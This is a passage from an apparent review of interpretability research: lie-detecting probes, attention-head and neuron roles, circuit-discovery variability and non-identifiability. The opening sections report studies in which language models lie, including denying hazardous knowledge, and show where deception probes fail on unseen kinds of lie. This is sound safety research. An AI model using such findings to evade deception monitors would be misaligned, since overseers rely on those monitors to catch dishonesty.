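Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes at every layer of six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the probes had to identify the deceptive arguments. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds through the network and then declined slightly. The peak was about 80% in the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and above 90% in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

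Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether the two-thirds rule holds for other lies. In the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1, they compared a layer 66% of the way through with one at 20%, the depth used in an earlier benchmark. They trained the probes mainly on direct false statements and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows the AUC of a standard linear probe. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

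| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two kinds of lie and much worse for the third. Its average score across all four was 0.46, compared with 0.485 for the earlier layer. A developer who had tested only the model's false claims about itself would have chosen the deeper layer, and the probe would have rated most of the wrong answers about hazardous topics as more honest than the truthful ones.

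For the fourth kind, changing the layer made almost no difference. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on examples of each kind of lie, using the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. For denials of hazardous knowledge, these probes scored 0.94 at the earlier depth and 0.95 at the deeper one. This suggests the main obstacle was the difference between the training lies and the test lies, so a better layer alone would probably not have solved the problem.

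The comparison is not a clean test of the two-thirds rule. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and did not check whether the differences were statistically significant. They also changed the model and the training data as well as the kind of lie, and they averaged activity over the whole answer, while Boxo and colleagues read only the last token. Still, a developer who borrows a layer from an earlier paper usually makes several of these changes at once.

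### Choosing a layer for lies not yet seen

A developer could instead choose the layer using validation data, held out from training and the final test. This worked poorly for two of the ten probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a study of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Validation selected layers 4 and 5, where both probes were close to chance on most tests. The researchers then used role-play examples to choose layers 22 and 36.

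The later layers gave stronger results, but not always in the right direction. For the first probe, scores on five tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.65 at layer 4, and from 0.17 to 0.86 at layer 22. The average barely changed, falling from 0.54 to 0.52. A developer who saw only the test with a score of 0.86 would think moving to layer 22 had fixed the probe.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in every model family tested, the best layer for a probe was the same in the base model and the chat model. A developer who retrains a model may therefore be able to keep the probe at the same layer. However, retraining a model is a smaller change than applying the probe to a new kind of lie.

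Good results at every layer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUC of at least 0.965 at every layer of a small Qwen model. But all the lies came from prompts that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The probe could have succeeded by recognising the game, so the choice of layer may have mattered little only because the task was too easy.

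Some researchers combine several layers so that a detector doesn't depend entirely on one that may be unsuitable. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, describes detectors that use six layers, fixed in advance at depths from 30% to 90% of the network. But if several of those layers rank a new kind of lie the wrong way round, as the deeper layer did for wrong answers about hazardous topics, the combined result could still be wrong.

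## Narrow prompts and the full range of text

Researchers who describe what an attention head or a neuron does see only what it does on the text they chose, which often comes from a few templates, such as the sentences about Mary and John. Critics of targeted search predict that roles assigned on such narrow prompts will not hold on ordinary text. Lie detectors have a similar limit, because developers can train them only on lies they already have, and the detectors often fail on other kinds.

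### A head that opposed the right answer

When Wang and colleagues studied the Mary sentences, they found heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the output, which they called name movers. They also found heads that lower the score of "Mary", which they called negative name movers. One of these was head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), or 10.7 for short. The label is accurate for these prompts, but it doesn't explain why the model has such a head, since training should discourage a head that only makes predictions worse.

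McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages modeled on GPT-2's training data. In their example, "All's fair in love and war", components in earlier layers predict "love" again after "and". At the position of "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

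The same thing happens in the Mary sentence. Earlier heads predict "Mary", a word already in the text, and head 10.7 suppresses it, though not by enough to change the model's first choice. But here copying gives the right answer, as it always does in this task, because the answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence. More prompts of the same kind therefore could not have shown that the head is useful when copying is a mistake.

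Copy suppression also explains a finding from another artificial task. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that lower the score of the token an induction head would predict. On repeated random tokens, 10.7 does this more than any other head in GPT-2 small, so researchers had probably given two names to one behaviour.

McDougall and colleagues checked the explanation on ordinary text by sampling from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In that sample, 80% of predictions met their criteria for copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on a choice of prompts. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary.

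Their headline figure, 76.9%, comes from a stripped-down version of the head. This version could respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and all it could do was lower the score of the token it attended to. McDougall and colleagues replaced everything else with averages. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original, using the KL divergence *D*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

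effect explained = 1 − (average *D* with the stripped-down head / average *D* with the head's direct effect removed).

A score of 100% would mean that copy suppression alone reproduces the head's direct effect on the output, and 0% would mean that it does no better than removing that effect. The 76.9% therefore measures how much of the effect copy suppression accounts for, not how often the head suppresses copying. Predictions that the head changes a lot count more toward the score. For the 1% of predictions that the head affects most, the score was 88.1%.

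The remaining 23% could come from other roles or from details of this one. McDougall and colleagues also did not explain exactly when the head suppresses copying or how strongly. But the choice between the two labels matters in practice, because someone who deleted a "negative name mover" to improve GPT-2's answers about Mary would make its predictions worse on general text.

This case partly supports both sides. The narrow task exposed an unusual head worth studying, as defenders of targeted search would expect, but the head's role became clear only on a much wider range of text.

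### A word that every prompt shared

Wang and colleagues also found that some heads pass on a signal about where the repeated name, "John", first appeared. Later heads use the signal to avoid that name. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the signal encodes, which could be the name's place in the sentence or its distance from the second "John".

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) broke the output of the attention layers into features and found that the important ones depended on whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

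They tested this by replacing the output of two attention layers at the second "John" with output from other sentences. Some of these sentences kept the same order around "and" but had different names and extra words at the start and between the two appearances of the repeated name. With these, the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, where 0% is the result of deleting the output. It retained 43% when the sentences differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and".

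Because "and" joins the two names in the original templates, Wang and colleagues could not use those prompts to distinguish "the first name in the sentence" from "the name before 'and'". They had located the right heads, and the prompts limited only what they could learn about the signal.

The usual test for induction heads, a repeated string of random tokens, is also too narrow, because it rarely includes matches of only one token. At most positions, several tokens in a row match the earlier text. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that seem redundant on this test. Kissane and colleagues varied the match length and found that when only one token matched, head 5.5 put about 70% of its attention on the token that should come next, while head 5.1 put less than 30% there. With longer matches, 5.1 also rose above 70%. On real text with long matches, shortening them to one token cut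 5.1's score from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

### Reading all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues also surveyed every head in GPT-2 small, not just those already well known. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention output and used the autoencoder's weights to estimate how much each head contributed to each feature. For each head, one of the researchers then read examples of text that activated the head's top ten features and judged whether the features had anything in common.

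In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the other 130, about 90%, probably have at least two unrelated roles. They found, for example, heads that copy prepositions and heads that combine several kinds of grammar and subject matter.

The method was rough. Ten features are a small sample, so a head that appears to have one role could have others further down the list. A reader could also count too many roles by missing a general pattern that connects seemingly unrelated features. For example, someone who had seen head 10.7 only on names and on random tokens might have counted two roles.

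The estimate also depends on how strictly a single role is defined. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting them as single-role heads would lower the estimate from 90% to about 85%, which is still a large majority.

Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, by ablation. Its features suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in a text and completes the random-looking codes at the end of web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated the 12 heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. This is good evidence that the head has two roles, but for most other heads the estimate rests on one person's reading.

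### Several jobs or one broader job

Anthropic's researchers examined fewer heads in more detail. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across a wide range of text and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model.

Earlier research had identified one of the heads as part of a mechanism for tracking line width, in which it helps the model count the characters since the last line break. On general text, Luger and colleagues found that the head also does two unrelated things. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's internal activity formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, and together these behaviours covered most of the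 examples the researchers read.

Even a wide range of text did not fully reveal these roles. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit they had seen no sign of in the examples.

Another head had a role in answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained one. The head seemed to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant, whether the text was a quiz, a sentiment classification or a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one broad role, but they had analysed only a handful of examples and could not describe the role precisely enough to test it on the rest.

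Both original labels were incomplete. "Line width" described only one of three separate functions, and "answer selection" probably described one instance of a single, broader function.

In a third head, narrow prompts revealed a mechanism that the researchers could not see in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities, claimed that all were in one country, and included one city from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on general text, where some examples didn't involve places and others listed places from one region with no odd one out. The researchers concluded that they had isolated a real part of what the head does, but not all of it. If they had published only the 98% figure, readers would reasonably have thought the head was a detector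 of the odd one out.

The choice of heads is still selective with HeadVis. Its typical workflow starts with a head that is extreme on some metric, because such heads are often doing something interpretable. Luger and colleagues also chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. Their cases show how a narrow label can fail, but not how often. The survey of GPT-2 small is better suited to estimating the frequency, although its judgements are rough.

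### Neurons with one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, gives a very different estimate for MLP neurons. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, an open model, about 90% of these halves had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

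In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But Cammarata gives an example of how a tool can make a neuron seem to have more roles than it does. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* but also seemed to fire on unrelated text. In many of those cases the next word was going to be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the text before the neuron fired.

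Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron they found in a Llama model adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. From a list of the texts that activate it, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated roles, but it makes the same contribution in both.

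In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general view but is a narrower result, because a neuron could make the same contribution in many largely unrelated contexts.

About 90% of heads have several roles, while about 90% of neurons have one. Part of the reason is structural. A neuron can add only one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down, or reversed, whereas a head can add many different vectors depending on what it attends to. As Luger and colleagues point out, this lets a head do unrelated jobs without later components confusing them.

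The two estimates also use different counting rules. Kissane and colleagues counted a head as having several roles if even one of its top ten features didn't fit. Cammarata looked for one main job and allowed for offshoots. Applying Cammarata's rule to heads would probably identify more with a single role. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure for neurons depends on what counts as "one thing" and how much weak activity a researcher includes.

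Concentrating on strong activity is itself a selection, although some evidence justifies it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main MLP neurons of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error on text rose by only 2.9%. Most of the model's neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but some had several.

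That figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep active. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore use far more neurons for each prediction, even if each neuron is easier to describe.

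Judging a component on ordinary text can also miss effects that matter for safety. A small average rise in error could hide a large effect on rare prompts, and disguised dangerous requests are rare on the web. Testing on ordinary text can correct the label for a neuron or head's main job, meaning what it does most often or most strongly in the sample. But a researcher who wants to know whether the component affects refusals still has to test it on requests that the model might refuse.

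### The tokens that count towards the score

Researchers can still get a misleading answer from a wide range of text if they average over very different tokens. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this in a common method for locating abilities in a model's layers.

The method compares two collections of text, in this case solutions to school maths problems and Wikipedia articles. Researchers disturb either the early or the late layers and record the damage, which is the drop in the model's accuracy at predicting tokens. They then calculate

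interaction = (early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia).

Li and colleagues disturbed the first or last third of each model's layers by moving their output 20% of the way towards its average, and scored the model on the token three places ahead. The interaction was positive in all five models they tested, which looks like evidence that the early layers specialise in maths.

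They then analysed three of the models by type of token. Tokens consisting only of whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the scored tokens in maths solutions but less than 3% in Wikipedia, partly because the models treat the space before a number as a separate token.

| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.025 | +0.52 | −0.025 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.043 | +0.82 | −0.033 |
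| Gemma 2 2B | +0.042 | +0.72 | −0.013 |

Leaving out whitespace reversed the result in all three models. The apparent role of the early layers came from a side effect in the late ones. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text, whatever the right answer was, so their accuracy on spaces rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This rise counts as negative damage, and subtracting it made the interaction positive.

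Replication across models, which defenders of targeted search often cite, would not have exposed this error, because the maths text is full of spaces whichever model processes it and so produces the same false pattern each time. The result also held with other pairs of texts. Whenever the two collections differed substantially in whitespace or in characters per token and the overall interaction was positive, removing whitespace made it negative.

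Li and colleagues' setting was unusual because most studies score the very next token. When they scored the next token under a different kind of disturbance, whitespace was no longer the problem, but they found another. A small positive effect on ordinary words mostly disappeared once they accounted for how many of those words the undisturbed model had predicted correctly. The disturbance mainly made correct predictions wrong, and the models had made more correct predictions in maths to begin with.

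Researchers can check for such effects with little extra work by scoring the predictions another way, as Weng and colleagues did with their lists of refusal words.

### The prompts on which a method works

Researchers also select prompts when they publish only the ones their method can explain. Anthropic (2025) introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model produces its answer to a single prompt. To make one, researchers break the model's activity into features and trace how those features influence one another and the output. Anthropic used the graphs to explain, among other things, how Claude plans rhymes and adds numbers.

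Anthropic reported that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and described the published examples as successes. "Satisfying insight" is a matter of judgement, but most papers don't report a success rate.

The published explanations can be right despite the low success rate. Anthropic's researchers tested several of them by altering the features and checking that the output changed as expected. But it is risky to generalise from them to the other three-quarters of prompts. The graphs probably work best where the mechanism is simple, so the published cases may make the model look simpler than it is.

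Suppose a chatbot refuses a plain request for a bomb recipe through a short chain of features, but refuses a disguised request through many weak influences. If researchers can read only the graph for the plain request, they will report the short chain as the mechanism for refusal. A developer who relied on that report would know least about how the chatbot handles disguised requests, which an attacker is more likely to use.

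Length also limits which prompts researchers can study. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, also from Anthropic, researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits even for prompts of only tens of words. Models now often work through thousands of words before they answer, so the prompts researchers could study this way were far from typical use.

Some of Anthropic's more recent work gives researchers less freedom to choose their prompts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted effort from trying to decompose whole models towards immediate safety problems, including investigations of real misbehaviour. In these investigations, the incident determines the prompt, so researchers can't swap it for one that their method handles better.

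## Whether different choices find different mechanisms or the same one

Researchers who study the same behaviour in the same model often attribute it to different parts, as the work on refusal shows. Critics of targeted search conclude that where researchers look determines which mechanism they find. But different lists of parts may describe the same mechanism, or the evidence may fit several mechanisms equally well, leaving no single right answer.

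### 7,561 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale tested how much a circuit depends on the researcher's choices with a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. The behaviour was the Mary task in GPT-2 small. Mahale counted an option as defensible only if it came from a published implementation, and fixed the plan before the main analysis began. Seven choices varied:

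- how to score the importance of each connection (seven options)
- how to ablate a connection (seven options)
- which comparison prompts to use (four options, for the five kinds of ablation that need them)
- which metric to use (four options)
- which threshold to use in setting the circuit's size (three options)
- which version of the prompts to use (two options)
- which random sample of prompts to draw (five options)

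These options give 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 analyses produced 3,218 different circuits.

Each circuit is a subset of the model's 32,491 connections. Mahale compared pairs of circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean over all pairs was 0.14, on a scale from 0 (no shared connections) to 1 (identical circuits).

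A low overlap score can arise when two circuits each lack part of the other, or when one contains the other. Suppose one circuit has connections *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and another has *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*. They share two connections out of six, so the overlap is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, and each circuit lacks half of the other. The first circuit also scores 0.33 against one that contains *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and eight more, because they share four connections out of twelve. Here the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, and the two could be the same finding with a stricter and a looser cut-off.

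The circuits had anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections, and these differences in size limit how much they can overlap. A circuit of 10 cannot overlap one of 10,000 by more than 0.001, and such pairs make up 18% of the total. Based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, even if all circuits of the same size had been identical and every smaller circuit had lain inside every larger one, the mean overlap would have been only about 0.29 and the median 0.05. The actual median was 0.04.

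Differences in circuit size therefore explain much of the headline figure, but not all of it. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two circuits were the same size and could have overlapped completely. Only 1% of all pairs overlapped by more than 0.8, so at most about one in twenty of the equal-sized pairs did.

### From circuits to statements

Mahale asked whether a company could rely on a circuit when writing the technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how widely the behaviour is spread. The program produced nine different statements.

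The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. If *N* analyses produce statement *c* a total of *n*₍c₎ times, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum over all statements of *n*₍c₎(*n*₍c₎ − 1)) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.53. The flip rate in the study was 0.73. Nine equally common statements would give about 0.89. The modal share, which is the proportion of analyses that lead to the most common statement, was 41%. Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if the modal share is high enough, at least 80% in the most lenient version of the rule.

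The most common statement was that the behaviour is widely spread and in early layers. The next most common, from 28% of the analyses, was that it is in a few components in late layers. These statements need not be contradictory, although Mahale regards them as such. A large circuit with most of its parts in early layers can contain a small circuit of late-layer components, and a strict cut-off might keep only the last steps of a longer process.

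The results with size held fixed support this reading in part. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowered the flip rate from 0.73 to 0.27, whereas standardising the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered it only to 0.59. But the rate stayed at about 0.27 even when the statement mentioned only the layers, so two researchers with equally large circuits would still have disagreed about where the behaviour is located more than a quarter of the time.

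Mahale had also predicted that the statements would vary about as much as statements based on random sets of connections. This prediction was wrong. At equal size, the flip rate was 0.27 for real circuits and 0.42 for random sets. Across all sizes together, the order reversed, with 0.73 for real circuits and 0.68 for random sets of the same sizes, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every head and every MLP layer and so always leads to the same statement. The circuits do contain information about the model, and a researcher's choices affect which part of it is reported.

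### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the method fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the kind of copying task that induction heads perform. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, based on the models' training text, or from a mixture of all four.

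An automated method tested connections one at a time and removed each one whose loss barely changed the output. Makou and colleagues ran it three times in each of the five conditions for each model, with new prompts each time, and got 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had a mean overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. From these results alone, a researcher could have reported that these models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

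But two runs on the same band differed almost as much, so most of the variation came from repeating the search. In the largest model, mean overlap was 0.385 for runs on the same band and 0.366 for runs on different bands.

To find out whether the remaining differences affected what the circuits do, the researchers used a transfer test. They started with a core of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose, both on prompts from that condition and on prompts from the others:

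transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on its own condition.

If the extra connections did something that only rare words need, adding them would do little for common words, and the ratio would be close to 0. If they were useful for any word, the ratio would be close to 1. In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. In the other four models, the ratio was between 0.81 and 0.96. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

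Redundancy can explain how different connections perform the same function. If either of two routes is enough for copying, the method can delete one but must then keep the other. Slightly different prompts could change which route it keeps, and such a change would not be evidence about how the model handles rare or common words.

The repeated runs fit this explanation. Only 1% to 2% of the connections found in a single condition appeared in all three runs, compared with 57% to 82% of the connections in the core. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Requiring all five was too strict, since the core alone kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, perhaps because different runs had kept different routes.

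Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, without using the circuits. In the four larger models, the output then followed the prompt that supplied the residual stream at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

To check whether the transfer test could detect a difference, the researchers also built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small models to use a cue at the start of the prompt to determine whether to copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same cue had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different cues had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of about −0.06. The transfer test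 can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

However, the circuits in the main experiment were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. That is plausible, and the pattern mostly reversed in a second task, on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger. Still, someone who extracted a circuit from common words alone would have missed connections that the model needs for rarer ones.

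### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale considered the possibility that the 3,218 circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism and rejected it. If they were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. On average, two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60% of prompts, but that figure includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

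κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. The average was 0.015.

This is good evidence that the circuits behave differently as stand-alone models, but weaker evidence that they reflect different mechanisms. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and make unrelated errors. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, yet kappa is exactly 0. Kappa then depends heavily on the few errors, which could come from whatever each circuit left out. At some of Mahale's circuit sizes, accuracy was only about 51%. Circuits that fail on about half of the prompts are poor accounts of the behaviour, so their disagreement may reveal little about how the full model works.

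In the copying study, pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Part of that agreement follows from the circuits' high accuracy, so the transfer and swapping tests are better evidence of whether the circuits share a mechanism.

The two studies also differ in how well their search methods work. Mahale used a family of fast methods that estimate the importance of every connection from gradients. Makou and colleagues tried a method from the same family on their copying task. Its circuits scored between 2% and 24%, while their main circuits, with the same number of connections, scored between 42% and 96%. It needed up to five times as many connections to recover half of the model's accuracy. Some of the variety in Mahale's results probably comes from circuits that are incomplete in different ways, though the Mary task may suit these methods better.

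How a researcher evaluates a circuit can hide this problem. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues evaluated their core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit can pass because the test includes connections that the search left out.

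The results are compatible. Changing the words while keeping the method produced circuits that functioned in mostly the same way, while changing the method, metric and threshold produced circuits that differed greatly in size and quality and supported different statements. The second finding is a concern for anyone who files or publishes a single circuit, even if the first holds everywhere, because readers see only the statement. But a high flip rate does not show that the model has many mechanisms. Both studies are also narrow. Mahale used one model and one task, while Makou and colleagues used one family of models and two tasks, and varied mainly how common the words were.

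### Tens of thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Neither study establishes whether there is a single mechanism to find. If several explanations fit, a problem called non-identifiability, even a perfect search could not determine which to choose. To see how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every possible circuit.

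One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. At least two procedures give the right answer:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The procedures give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs but compute different intermediate values. To explain the network, researchers need to know which procedure it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

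Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 did the task perfectly. For each of the 85, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with the two procedures above and searching for neurons that could carry out their steps. For each candidate, they changed a step in the procedure, made the matching change to the neurons' activity, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both procedures were represented among the 159 arrangements that passed perfectly. This is a demanding causal test by the field's standards, but it could not determine which procedure the network used.

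Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible even if they described the same procedure in different neurons, so these counts do not mean that the network had 45,543 different procedures. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added random noise, so an explanation has very little behaviour to account for, and a richer task would rule out many more candidates.

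As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a single one either, because several were equally simple.

Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the researchers added logic gates for the network to compute, up to about four, and showed no clear change beyond that. A network with more tasks probably has less spare capacity for redundant ways to compute the same output. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which could make their mechanisms easier to identify, but they also have far more components.

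Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. The largest case Méloux and colleagues examined was a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they could search only its last few layers, which had at most three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should explain why.

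The copying study partly extends this evidence to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Makou and colleagues distinguish between a search that gives unstable results, a behaviour that several minimal circuits can reproduce, and a model that actually contains several independent routes. Their results directly support the first two. The third is possible, but they did not test it, which would have required ablating several circuits together.

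In their paper on the random BERT network, Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability is the root cause of many findings that critics treat separately. If many explanations fit equally well, a change of dataset, method or setting leads the researcher to a different one. Non-identifiability matters less to someone who wants only to predict or control a model. For instance, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

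### Two explanations of the same arithmetic

Researchers gave rival explanations of one network, and later work largely reconciled them. The network is given two ways to rearrange five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. With four objects, for example, swapping the first and third turns 1 2 3 4 into 3 2 1 4, and reversing the order then gives 4 1 2 3. The correct output is the rearrangement that turns 1 2 3 4 directly into 4 1 2 3. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and a network with one hidden layer can learn to combine these rearrangements perfectly.

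Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. For inputs *a* and *b*, the network would then score each possible answer *c* by

score(*c*) = sum of the diagonal of ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹),

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*. When *c* is the right answer, it cancels the other two and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum.

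They had extensive evidence for their theory. Scores of this kind from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The entries of the same matrices appeared in the weights, and the product appeared in the activity of the hidden neurons. Ablating the components that were important under the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did not hurt it and often improved it.

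Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and "came to completely different conclusions". They examined the input to individual neurons, just before the step that sets negative values to zero, and found that nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values there. Each value corresponded to a coset, a family of shuffles that have something in common, such as putting a certain object in a certain place.

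In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron adds a number for the first shuffle to a number for the second. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined shuffle puts, say, object 1 in place 5. If they don't cancel, the network can rule out every answer that puts object 1 there. Five objects and five places give 25 such facts, which together identify the answer. Stander and colleagues also tested this account by intervening on the network.

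Each team examined the same kind of network, found a real pattern and supported its explanation with causal tests. Chughtai and colleagues extended a theory from earlier work on a simpler kind of arithmetic, while Stander and colleagues started from the values of single neurons.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both patterns hold in the same neurons. The patterns are connected because the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, much as the shuffles rearrange objects. In the most common case, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. A neuron based on such a set has both patterns the earlier teams reported, and any neuron with both patterns must have this form.

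Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the matrix account did not explain how the neurons multiply anything. The coset account ignored one set of the network's parameters and allowed many possible values for the neurons, some of which would not work. The new account also solved the old puzzle of why the networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another. The first set needs five vectors and 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

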